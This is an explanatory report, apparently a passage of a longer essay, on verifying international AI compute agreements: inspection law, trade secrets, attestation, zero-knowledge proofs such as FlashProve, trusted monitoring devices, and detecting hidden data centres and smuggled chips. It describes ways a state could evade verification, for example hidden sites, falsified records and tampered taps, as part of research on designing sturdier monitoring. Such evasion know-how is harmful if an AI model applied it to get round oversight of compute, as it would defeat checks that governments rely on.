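Amodei calls the proposal an early outline, and it is not yet a bill. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has dismissed it as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. The objection has some basis, because large developers could afford permanent evaluators more easily than small developers could. It is weaker against access than against the rest of the plan, because Anthropic would be opening its own records to people it couldn't remove.

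### Do inspectors need a warrant?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that a workplace safety inspector needed a warrant to search an Idaho plumbing and electrical company whose owner had turned him away. The inspector could get a warrant by showing a judge that the government had chosen the company under a general, neutral plan, even without evidence that the company had done anything wrong. A scheme that selects data centres at random should easily meet this standard.

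The US Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it counted only four (alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and car scrapyards) and refused to add hotels. AI companies have operated with much less regulation than those four industries, so a law that let inspectors enter without a warrant would be open to challenge.

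Congress faced the same problem with the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspections of private factories. The Senate set conditions when it approved the convention in 1997, and a 1998 law put them into effect. Inspectors first ask the owner for consent. If the owner refuses a routine visit to a declared plant, the US government applies for an administrative warrant, which requires no suspicion. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant, so it must show a judge probable cause to believe that a search will find evidence of a violation.

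Lawmakers could copy this arrangement for AI. Routine visits would rarely fail for lack of a warrant. Challenge inspections would be harder, because the evidence for a warrant might come from a foreign government's secret sources, and that government might not want an American judge to see it. The 1998 law also lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection. If an AI agreement came with a similar exception, the United States could use it to refuse inspections of the projects its rivals most wanted to see.

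A warrant normally authorises a particular search, not a network tap that stays in place for years. To allow permanent monitoring, Congress would probably have to make it a condition of running a large data centre, much as nuclear power plants accept resident inspectors as part of a licensing system.

### Trade secrets

Companies can't usually refuse a lawful demand simply because it concerns a trade secret. The law mainly limits what the government may do with the secret afterwards.

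The leading American case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), about data a pesticide maker had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may have to pay compensation if it discloses data after promising confidentiality. But a company that submits data knowing that the law allows disclosure cannot claim compensation. Congress could therefore require developers to show their code to inspectors, as long as the law stated clearly who else might see it.

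Publishing what companies disclose is riskier. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to submit the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish them. For chemical inspections, the 1998 law also lets companies sue the US government for compensation if an international inspector takes or reveals their secrets.

In the EU, the Commission and its experts have to keep business secrets confidential, but the Commission can release information that a company considers secret if it finds an overriding interest in disclosure. It has to warn the company, let it object, and then give reasons for its decision. By contrast, when METR published its assessment, Anthropic decided what to redact.

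### Source code in trade agreements

Some trade agreements restrict demands for source code. Governments wrote these clauses to stop countries from making foreign companies hand over their code as a condition of selling their software.

Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, bars each country from requiring access to source code as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software owned by someone from another member country. The ban also covers algorithms written in that code. A broad exception lets a regulator or court require the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, if it protects the code from unauthorised disclosure.

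Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, a trade pact whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and Britain, contains a similar ban. It applies only to mass-market software and not to software used for critical infrastructure. Unlike the USMCA, the CPTPP has no explicit exception for investigations, although a member can require changes to source code to make software comply with its laws. Both agreements have general exceptions, including one for essential security interests.

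These clauses are a much smaller obstacle to AI verification than they first appear:

- They apply only to software owned by someone from another member country, so the United States can demand code from American companies. China belongs to neither agreement, so neither would limit a deal between Washington and Beijing.
- They mention source code but not weights, training data, chip counts or visits to data centres. A company might argue that weights are part of its software, but no programmer wrote them as code.
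- They restrict conditions for market access. A request made during an investigation of a model that is already on sale is easier to defend than a rule that every developer must hand over its code before release.

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill comes closest to a conflict, because it would forbid developers from releasing a model if they refused to provide its code. A Canadian developer could object that this makes access to source code a condition of sale. The government could reply that it was asking for the code as part of a specific examination, or that the tests served national security. Congress could avoid most of the dispute by having evaluators start with the weights and ask for code only when the tests left a particular question unanswered, as the EU already does for high-risk systems.

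## Can compliance be checked without giving away secrets?

A company has to comply with its own government's lawful demands, but a state can refuse a rival's inspectors. It has good reason to refuse if they would learn far more than whether it is keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of revealing too much is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though arms races leave both sides poorer.

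Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating, the more familiar explanation, does not fully account for why arms control agreements are rare. They say a state can always prove its good faith by letting inspectors go wherever they like. States hardly ever offer such access, because an inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base.

### When no level of access will do

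Coe and Vaynman model the problem as a bargain between two states. One could secretly build a weapon, and the other wants assurance that it won't. A deal has to meet two requirements:

- Monitoring must make detection likely enough that cheating doesn't pay. The faster a state could build the weapon, and the more it would gain from having it, the closer the monitoring has to be.
- Monitoring must not reveal so much that the other state would gain more by exploiting what it learned, for example by attacking, than by keeping the deal.

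Inspections thorough enough to deter cheating can reveal too much, as an invented example shows. Suppose a state will cheat unless it has at least a 60 percent chance of being caught, but any inspections with more than a 40 percent chance of catching it would reveal enough about its defences to make an attack worthwhile. No inspection scheme could then deter cheating without making an attack worthwhile. If engineers found a way to check the same things while revealing less, they might raise the 40 percent limit to 70 percent, and any scheme with a 60 to 70 percent chance of catching cheating would work.

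Governments don't need inspectors if their satellites and spies can detect cheating reliably enough. The model implies that if inspections revealed only cheating, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the two sides could agree on more inspections. For AI, techniques that protect secrets are therefore as important as techniques that catch more violations.

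Coe and Vaynman find this conflict between checking compliance and protecting secrets in three periods. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections, although it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, and the great powers were most successful at limiting large warships, which their spies could monitor without inspectors. During the Cold War, the superpowers agreed to the INF Treaty's inspections once they judged that these posed little risk to their other secrets.

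These arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the problem is common. It is harder to tell how often it was decisive, since a government that dislikes a deal for other reasons can also complain about spying. But the complaint has a basis in fact, because American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, according to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021).

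The severity of the conflict depends on what else inspectors might see. Coe and Vaynman expect the least trouble when the things to be inspected are large, few and run by civilian companies in an open society. Inspections are most dangerous for a closed state that keeps the things to be inspected among its military secrets. By this standard, an ordinary commercial data centre should be fairly safe to inspect, but a cluster of chips that also serves the armed forces would be much harder to inspect safely, in either the United States or China.

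### More inferences from the same records

Daley argues that AI makes the conflict worse, because better analysis extracts more information from the same records. Even if a government gives its rival only regular summaries confirming that each cluster stayed within the agreed limit, several months of summaries might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of which chips were working could show how reliable the country's computing is. The rival could combine these with satellite images, power use, hiring and scientific publications to estimate when the next model will be ready. It could also store everything and analyse it again years later with better AI, so a government has to guess what future systems might infer from the data it hands over.

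Daley describes a loop in which a government that fears such inferences shares less, leaving its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country then demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying. A better monitoring tool can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

To slow this loop, Daley wants monitoring systems to be "filterable", meaning that the inspected party can check what a system collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on a promise that inspectors will ignore everything else. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six narrow verification tasks. Daley calls it "conjecture" that anyone could do the same for a whole data centre against a hostile state.

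Daley's argument is plausible, but it includes no measurements of how much a rival could infer from real chip records. Some of the information is no longer secret. Vaynman points out that a state loses little by revealing the location of a military base that commercial satellites already photograph, and the same is true of the largest data centres. But Vaynman expects the use of AI for monitoring to make arms control agreements less likely overall, partly because neither side could be sure what information the other's algorithms were extracting.

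### Which access exposes which secrets

The parties to an AI agreement would have several kinds of secret to protect, and no single form of access exposes them all:

| Secret | Access that could expose it | Access that reveals little about it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Copies of the model for testing or recomputation; checkpoints | Counting chips; measuring current |
| Training methods | Code and logs; evaluators inside the company; to some extent, the wiring between chips | Counting chips |
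| Customers' data | Questions and answers used for recomputation; usage logs; training data | Counting chips; measuring current |
| Military uses | Sampled requests; interviews; records of who uses which chips | Counting chips at a site with many users |
| Layout of security | Site visits; cameras; plans of the network | Remote tests of the model |

Leaking a model's weights would do the most immediate damage, while seeing how a company arranges its servers might only save a competitor some guesswork. Negotiators can therefore accept site visits more easily than handing over copies of the weights, even though a visit exposes more kinds of physical detail.

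The simplest protection is to keep secrets away from the things inspectors need to see. A government could do its most sensitive military work in a separate building with too few chips for a large training run. Inspectors could rule out such a run by counting the chips and checking that the building had no fast connection to other sites. They would learn how many chips the military used there but nothing about the work. This wouldn't help verify a ban on certain military uses, because those uses might need very few chips.

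### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for protecting secrets during a visit. In a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals relevant to the convention, and it may ask inspectors to choose some of the buildings at random instead of entering them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a violation in the places it closes off. States have tried out these rules only in exercises.

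In a data centre, the host could turn off screens, hide the labels on cables and cover racks that hold unrelated equipment. If inspectors suspected that a covered rack contained AI chips, the host could let them measure its electricity use. A rack that draws very little power can't be running many AI chips, though it could hold chips that are switched off.

Inspectors would still learn something from walking through the building. Vaynman observes that a host can control where an inspector goes and for how long, but can't stop the inspector from looking around. The host can confiscate notes, but the inspector will still remember what they saw. A fixed camera is easier to control, because the two sides can agree on its resolution and what it points at.

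Managed access works less well for code. Inspectors can judge a covered rack by its power use, but a reviewer who sees only half of a program has no similar way to tell what the other half does.

### Yes-or-no answers

Another way to limit what inspectors learn is to agree on the question in advance and give them only the answer. OPCW inspectors can run their chemical analyser in a "blinded" mode, which compares a sample with a database of relevant chemicals and shows only the matches, so a company's other ingredients stay hidden. Similarly, the scanner at Votkinsk only had to measure a missile's second stage, because the banned missile and the legal one had identical first stages, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*.

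For AI, inspectors might ask whether a cluster used more than the declared number of FLOP last month. The answer is yes or no, which is one bit of information. Inspectors who received one such answer a day would collect 365 bits in a year, far too few to steal a model's weights.

But a few bits can reveal one valuable fact. If inspectors could choose the FLOP threshold in each question, they could halve the possible range for the size of a secret training run each time. Ten questions would narrow it to about a thousandth of the original range. An agreement would therefore have to fix the threshold as well as the wording, and limit how often inspectors could ask.

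Fixed questions also prevent inspectors from following up on something odd. They work better for exact measurements than for judgements. For example, readers needed the redacted evidence to assess METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress.

### Equipment that stays on the site

Checking compliance requires calculations on secret data. If the checkers took the data away, they would have the secrets, and if the host did the calculations alone, it could lie about the result. Several designs therefore keep the checking equipment inside the host's building and let only the result leave. The sealed computers that recompute samples of declared work operate this way, as would a jointly trusted data centre.

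*If you can't trust then verify*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a version called the Glass Perimeter, in which each side uses its own computers. Data enter the building through a fibre-optic cable, and a splitter sends the same light to both sides' machines. Another splitter copies everything that leaves. The two sets of electronics exchange signals only as light and never touch, which makes it harder for one side to tamper with the other's computers. The idea is at an early stage of development, according to the post.

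With the Glass Perimeter, neither side has to trust the other's calculations, but the checkers' machines still receive the host's data. The host has to make sure that the machines have no other way to send the data out, and it can't let them leave the site with anything in their memory. But if the host destroys the machines, the checkers can no longer find out whether someone tampered with them.

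### Chips that report what they ran

Some chips can supply evidence of what they are running, a process called attestation. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. When a program starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software, and possibly of the model's weights, and signs it with the key. A checker uses the manufacturer's public records to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip, then compares the hash with that of the approved program. The chip also encrypts the data it works on, so even the data centre's operator should be unable to read it.

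At the AViD workshop, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, which develops privacy technology, described how attestation could let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights and without showing the developer the test questions. Hiding the questions would be especially useful when they concern biological weapons, because the questions themselves may be classified.

What attestation reveals depends on the program it reports on. If the approved program outputs only a verdict, the checker learns the verdict and which software produced it. Attestation is available on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025) says it can be used on a limited scale for work that is not very sensitive. A system that could protect a state's most valuable secrets might take a few years of intense effort to build.

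*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that attestation shifts trust to the chip manufacturer's keys and internal software, and to the chip's resistance to attempts to read its secrets from outside. In an agreement between the United States and China, the Chinese government might suspect Nvidia of giving the US government a backdoor, while the US government might suspect that Chinese engineers, who could examine the chips for years, had extracted a key and were forging reports.

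*AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that a chip's own reports, known as attestation, are probably not enough when a hostile state controls the data centre, and recommends adding measurements from outside the chip. Attestation better suits a company that wants to reassure a customer or regulator, since the company is less able to attack the chips and has more to lose if caught.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

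A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Vaynman cites nuclear inspections as one use, where inspectors could confirm that two warheads are the same without learning their design. In a method devised by physicists at Princeton, inspectors would send neutrons through a warhead onto a set of detectors. The pattern would normally reveal what was inside, so the host secretly gives each detector a starting count that cancels it out. For example, if a genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons through to one detector and 450 to another, the host starts the first at 700 and the second at 550. If the warhead is genuine, every detector ends at about 1,000, and the inspectors learn nothing else.

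The host could cheat by choosing starting counts to suit a fake. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two sets of detectors that are supposed to be identical. The inspectors choose at random which set to use on the warhead in question and which to use on a warhead they already accept as genuine. If the host has prepared one set for a fake, it has a 50% chance of being caught each time.

Proofs about computations rely on random checks too. In a common method, the prover writes down every step of a calculation as a long list of numbers and turns the list into a curve. Two different curves that each encode 1,000 numbers meet at fewer than 1,000 points. The chance that they match at a point picked at random from a million is therefore less than one in a thousand, and the chance that they match at ten such points is less than one in 10^30.

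The prover first publishes a hash of its curve, so it can't change the curve later. A further hash determines which points the checker examines, so the prover can't choose them. Random numbers mixed into the curve hide the real values. The checker has no correct curve to compare against, so a real system tests whether the calculation's steps are consistent with each other at those points. One wrong step makes the test fail at almost every point, so the checker needs to examine only a few.

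### What FlashProve can prove, and what it costs

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that applies such proofs to large language models. Anthropic built it with researchers from the universities EPFL and MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. It lets a user confirm that an answer came from a particular model, without seeing the model's weights:

1. The provider calculates a fingerprint of the weights, called a commitment, and publishes it. From then on, the provider can't substitute other weights without the proofs failing.
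2. The model answers a request.
3. A chip goes through the calculation again and produces a proof that the committed weights led to this answer.
4. The user checks the proof on an ordinary computer.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available Meta model with 400 billion weights, of which it uses about 17 billion for each token. The first step took about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). A single H100 chip then proved about 110 tokens per second. Each proof was about 19 megabytes and took 17 seconds to check.

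*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports, from Anthropic's figures, that proving an answer takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as producing it. Pogorelec puts it more precisely at about 72 times across the test runs and 94 times at the heaviest load. This is still a large improvement. *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026*, a researcher's note on a talk in May, reports that proving AI computations takes more than 1,000 times as much computing as running them. The only earlier proof of Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve can prove the same number in about nine seconds when it works on many requests at once.

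Checkers could ask for proofs of a random sample of answers, since a 72-fold overhead would make it impractical for a provider to prove every one. The earlier monitoring example used a sample of 3,000 of a site's 17 billion daily requests. If each sampled request contained 1,024 tokens and the model were no harder to prove than Maverick, one H100 could prove the whole sample in about eight hours.

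FlashProve can't yet do this in practice. Anthropic describes it as "intermediate progress", and it has several limitations:

- It accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, as Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, notes. That is less than 1,000 words, while AI agents routinely work with far longer texts.
- It proves a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, according to Song, whereas providers normally use the rounded decimal arithmetic built into AI chips. The two versions can give different answers, especially on long texts or when two possible next words score almost the same. An honest provider might then be unable to prove the answer it gave.
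- The security guarantees have computer-checked mathematical proofs, but Anthropic doesn't promise that the technical paper, the version in those proofs and the working code all match. Someone has to compare them by hand.

Occasional proof failures could also leak information, because whether a proof fails depends partly on hidden numbers inside the model. A user who sends enough requests could learn something from the pattern of failures. Song argues that a system can't be strictly zero-knowledge if such failures ever happen.

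Song, an independent researcher, has designed a successor that avoids the whole-number version by checking random samples of the model's actual calculations. It is also meant to hide the provider's private instructions and the model's hidden reasoning. But at its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation for every answer and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch large substitutions, such as a cheaper model answering the whole request. Lowering the share that can be skipped to 10 percent would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. So far, Song has tested full proofs mainly on small models. A single proof for one with 0.6 billion weights took seven and a half minutes.

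For an agreement between states, the larger limitation is that such a proof only connects an answer to a set of weights. It doesn't show that those weights are safe or that the chips did nothing else that day. FlashProve is also designed for a user who already has the question and the answer. An inspector who checked the proofs in the user's place would therefore see customers' conversations, unless a further proof or a sealed computer hid them.

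Evaluators could use fingerprinting sooner. If they record the fingerprint of the model they test, users can later confirm that they are getting the same model. At least for short answers, this would expose a developer that shows inspectors one model and sells another.

No comparable system exists for large training runs. Researchers at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab are working on proofs of how much computing a model's training used. If proving a training run also took 72 times as much computing as the run, the 10^26 FLOP example would need about 2.1 million extra chips for 100 days. Developers would therefore have to prove a small random sample of the steps instead.

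### Trusting the monitoring equipment

Each side can check a zero-knowledge proof on its own computer in its own country, which it cannot do with a tap, camera or sealed computer inside a data centre. Both governments have to trust any such device. The host worries that it contains a hidden transmitter, and the other side worries that the host has added a way to make it falsely report compliance.

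The two sides can reduce these suspicions by designing the device together. From 2007, Britain and Norway jointly developed a radiation detector for inspecting nuclear warheads. It measures radiation from a closed container but shows only a green or red light. Working together lets each side understand every part of the device and object to anything unnecessary. For AI, researchers at the AViD workshop suggested publishing sensor designs so that anyone could look for hidden functions.

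Vaynman adds that well-known and even outdated technology is easier to trust, because both sides understand what it can collect. Physicists at Princeton followed this logic when they built a radiation detector around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple II home computer. The processor is simple enough to examine in detail, and its makers are very unlikely to have sabotaged it for a weapons inspection decades later.

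A clean design doesn't guarantee that every copy follows it, so the parties also need random selection. Suppose the checkers build 20 identical taps, and the host picks one at random to install and takes the other 19 apart. If the checkers put transmitters in two or more, the host is certain to take at least one of those apart. Their best chance is to alter only one tap, which the host would install one time in twenty.

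The checkers can also take home and examine unused copies of a device, chosen at random from the same batch, because the host won't let the device itself leave the building once it has handled secret data. If the host made the devices, this gives the checkers a chance to find any hidden way of faking results.

The method is weaker for large numbers of devices. If a data centre needs 1,000 taps, the host could order 1,100 and take 100 apart. If 11 of the 1,100 had been altered, the host would have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one, but if only one had been altered, the chance of finding it would be 9 percent. A spy may need only one transmitter, so the host would also have to shield the installed taps and keep a copy of everything they send.

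Random selection works only if taking a device apart reveals any alteration. That is realistic for a glass splitter or a 1970s processor, but a tap that hashes the traffic on a data centre's fastest cables needs modern chips, in which a saboteur could hide a flaw that neither side could find. The parties could instead split the light between two taps, one built by each side, and compare the hashes. The checkers could then trust the hashes from their own tap, but the host would still have to make sure that the checkers' tap sent out nothing else.

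## What would inspectors miss?

Chip counts, network taps and code reviews can help to show that a government is keeping its promises at its declared data centres, but they reveal nothing about undeclared ones. Visits to Iraq's known nuclear sites likewise revealed nothing about its secret sites.

Baker and colleagues set verifiers four tasks: confirming that declared jobs took place as described, that these jobs followed the rules, and that known data centres ran no other large jobs, and searching for undeclared data centres. A cheat will exploit whichever task verifiers do least well. If verifiers would catch 95 percent of cheats at declared sites but only 30 percent of those with a hidden site, a cheat who knows this will build a hidden site and face a 30 percent risk of being caught.

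### Chips outside the records

Verifiers can't tell whether chips are missing unless they know how many exist. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage to estimate how many AI chips the main vendors have supplied. Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would match their combined top speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide, but such totals don't show where each chip is.

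Even small gaps in the records could hide enough chips for a large secret project. If verifiers could account for 99 percent of 20 million chips, 200,000 would still be missing, enough to complete the 10^26 FLOP run from the earlier example in about two weeks. Verifiers would have to account for more than 99.98 percent to leave fewer than 3,000 missing. The missing chips would probably belong to many owners, and some would be missing only because of careless bookkeeping, so a gap is weak evidence of cheating, but verifiers couldn't rule cheating out from the records alone.

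Smuggling makes the records less complete. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

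Epoch AI combined two methods to get this figure. First, it added up the amounts alleged in court cases and press reports, nearly 300,000 in total, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each probably sold, and got about 700,000. The first method depends heavily on assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and thinks the true share could be as low as a tenth or well over half.

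Many of the smuggled chips may not be especially hard to find now. Selling them is legal inside China, and one broker arranged a $120 million order for an electrical appliance maker. Such owners might declare their chips if an agreement promised not to punish anyone for the smuggling.

Verifiers can find some gaps by comparing records from different sources. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 went. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

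These comparisons work only if the two sets of records are separate, so they are less useful for chips that a country makes for itself. This is a smaller problem in China for now, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's output would still be far more than a secret project with 3,000 chips would need.

### Small, military and foreign sites

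*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) gives a range of 335 to 1,325 for the 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts. The same research puts the number of data centres above 0.1 megawatts, enough for fewer than 100 H100s, at 10,000 to 30,000. If training spreads over many small sites, verifiers will have to consider thousands of buildings instead of hundreds.

Satellites and visits to suspicious buildings would work poorly if AI chips were spread across many small sites. Tracking the chips from the factory would still work, according to Baker and colleagues, because it doesn't depend on the size of each site. Whistleblower programmes would also still work, because people would have to run the sites and could report them.

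Military sites are difficult for a different reason, which is that other governments may know exactly where a base is but have no right to enter it. Scher and Thiergart caution that methods for spotting underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from anything else underground. A base may also generate its own electricity, so its consumption wouldn't appear in the grid's records. Verifiers would have to rely mainly on intelligence and on records of where chips went.

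A government could also use chips in a country that hasn't joined the agreement. Renting computing power abroad is already common. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to computing power equal to about 2.8 million H100s, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and a large part of this is in foreign data centres that Chinese customers use over the internet. US export rules generally allow such rentals, and inspectors in China would not see the chips.

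Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep AI chips in countries that cooperate. Cloud companies could also be required to report violations by their customers. The other parties could treat a company as an accomplice if it failed to report a violation it should have noticed.

### Finding a site from outside

Satellite images can reveal a large building with heavy cooling equipment, and electricity records can reveal a customer that uses a lot of power around the clock, but neither proves that the site is a data centre. An electricity company can see a 10-megawatt data centre, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, but smelters, chemical plants and large hospitals also use power on that scale. The two methods work better together, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still use an abnormal amount of electricity.

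Electricity records will become less useful as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the same amount of computing would need about a quarter of the power after three years.

People can recognise a secret project that no satellite could identify. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, not counting many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Baker and colleagues propose programmes that would let employees see some of what their employer had declared and meet verifiers regularly in private. An employee who knew a declaration was false could then say so, perhaps anonymously and for a reward.

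Spies don't need the suspected government's permission, but the government can counter them by using a small, carefully chosen team and watching its members closely. AI may make that easier, because developers will need fewer engineers as AI takes over their work.

Harack and colleagues conclude that outside observation can show a country's activities in broad outline, such as its investment in chips and power, but can't reliably show what the chips compute. That may be enough to choose a site for inspectors to ask to visit.

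### How the six layers work together

Each of Baker and colleagues' six layers should be able to work alone, but network taps and current sensors can't find a hidden data centre, because nobody would have installed them there. For this task, those two layers use other methods:

| Layer | Answer to undeclared data centres | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | Chips stop working properly unless verifiers regularly renew their permission | Older chips lack the feature, and flaws in hardware are hard to repair |
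| Network taps | Sealed servers that refuse forbidden work | Engineers have to develop and install them first |
| Sensors | Inspectors track samples of chips from the factory until their destruction | Many chips are already in use |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report a secret site | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Staff contradict each other or reveal something by accident | Some people lie well |
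| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

The methods that use taps and sensors can replace one another. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, financial audits and public information only as supplements, because a determined state could get around them. These supplements can still help indirectly. For example, a state that builds an unusual data centre to avoid satellites may need specialist builders, who could reveal the project.

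Few of the technical defences are ready. Replacing chips that lack secure features with 4 million new ones would cost $120 billion, at $30,000 each. Verifiers could start using whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence much sooner, but nobody knows how reliably these would expose a well-guarded project.

### Combining imperfect layers

Several unreliable layers of verification can together give a good chance of detecting a breach. If three independent layers would detect a particular breach with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the chance that at least one detects it is 0.79.

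The probability of detection is lower if the same trick can defeat more than one layer. Suppose the first two layers both use records from a company that the cheating government controls, and the second never detects anything that the first misses. The second layer then adds nothing, and the three together detect the breach with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65. If the government can falsify the records so well that both layers fail, the probability falls to 0.3, that of the third layer alone.

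Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent". This is plausible for chips' security features and spies' reports, which fail for different reasons. It is less convincing for whistleblower programmes and interviews, since staff who are too loyal or frightened to report a breach will probably also lie about it when asked. But the layers can also strengthen each other. A state that wants to sabotage the chips' security features needs engineers to do it, and any of them could become a whistleblower.

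### How long a hidden run takes

The 10^26 FLOP run needs about 2.9 million chip-days. A hidden site with 3,000 chips would take about 967 days, or more than two and a half years, to complete it, and verifiers would have that long to notice the site.

If the three layers had a 79 percent chance of detecting the site each year, and the years were independent, they would have about a 98 percent chance of detecting it before the run ended. A hidden site with 29,000 chips would finish the run in 100 days, and the same layers would have only a 35 percent chance of detecting it in time. In practice, the larger site would be easier to notice. The years also aren't fully independent, because a cover story that works in the first year may keep working.

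Governments also need time to respond. Baker and colleagues list steps governments could take when the evidence is unclear: ask for an explanation, investigate a particular site, demand closer checks, or demand that some chips stop temporarily. If the response took six months, verifiers would still have about a 97 percent chance of finding the 3,000-chip site early enough. But the 100-day run would be over before governments had finished responding, even if verifiers found it on the first day.

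### Better training methods and rules written in FLOP

A limit in FLOP limits ability only if a given amount of computing produces roughly the same ability each year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this by training small models with the public data and methods of different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. If these gains multiply, the computing needed fell by a factor of about 44, or an average of almost half each year.

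The experiments were tiny by current standards, so the rate for the largest models may be different. But if it continued, a hidden site could match the ability of today's 10^26 FLOP run much sooner:

| Hidden chips | With today's methods | With methods two years from now | With methods five years from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 97 days | 27 days | 4 days |
| 3,000 | 2.6 years | 9 months | 6 weeks |
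| 300 | 26 years | 7.5 years | 1.1 years |

Progress can also come in larger jumps. The AI company Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about one-fiftieth of the FLOP. Magic used roughly 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. By Magic's figures, DeepSeek's training run was about eight times over the 10^24 FLOP limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, while Magic's was far below it. Magic compared how well the two models predict text, before the further training that makes a model useful as an assistant or agent.

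Recent data from OpenAI suggest that progress may be speeding up. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record of loss in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed this record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

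This doesn't mean that developers now need a seventh of the computing, because loss also falls when a developer uses more chips, and the loss figures alone don't separate the two causes. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the rapid fall might be temporary. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects measurement error partly explains the shape of the curve. The post doubts this but notes that OpenAI used a small sample.

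Even if gw is right, governments that set a FLOP limit in a 2025 treaty, after three years of slow progress in pretraining, could have found it out of date within months. They could lower the limit as methods improve, but each reduction would bring more sites under the rule, including smaller ones. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by almost half each year while the world's computing capacity doubles every nine months, the share of the world's chips needed for that ability falls by almost 80% a year.

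Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification can keep any fixed level of ability out of reach indefinitely. They think it should cover the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the same abilities spread. Limits on chip production, and perhaps on large experiments with new training methods, could give governments more time.

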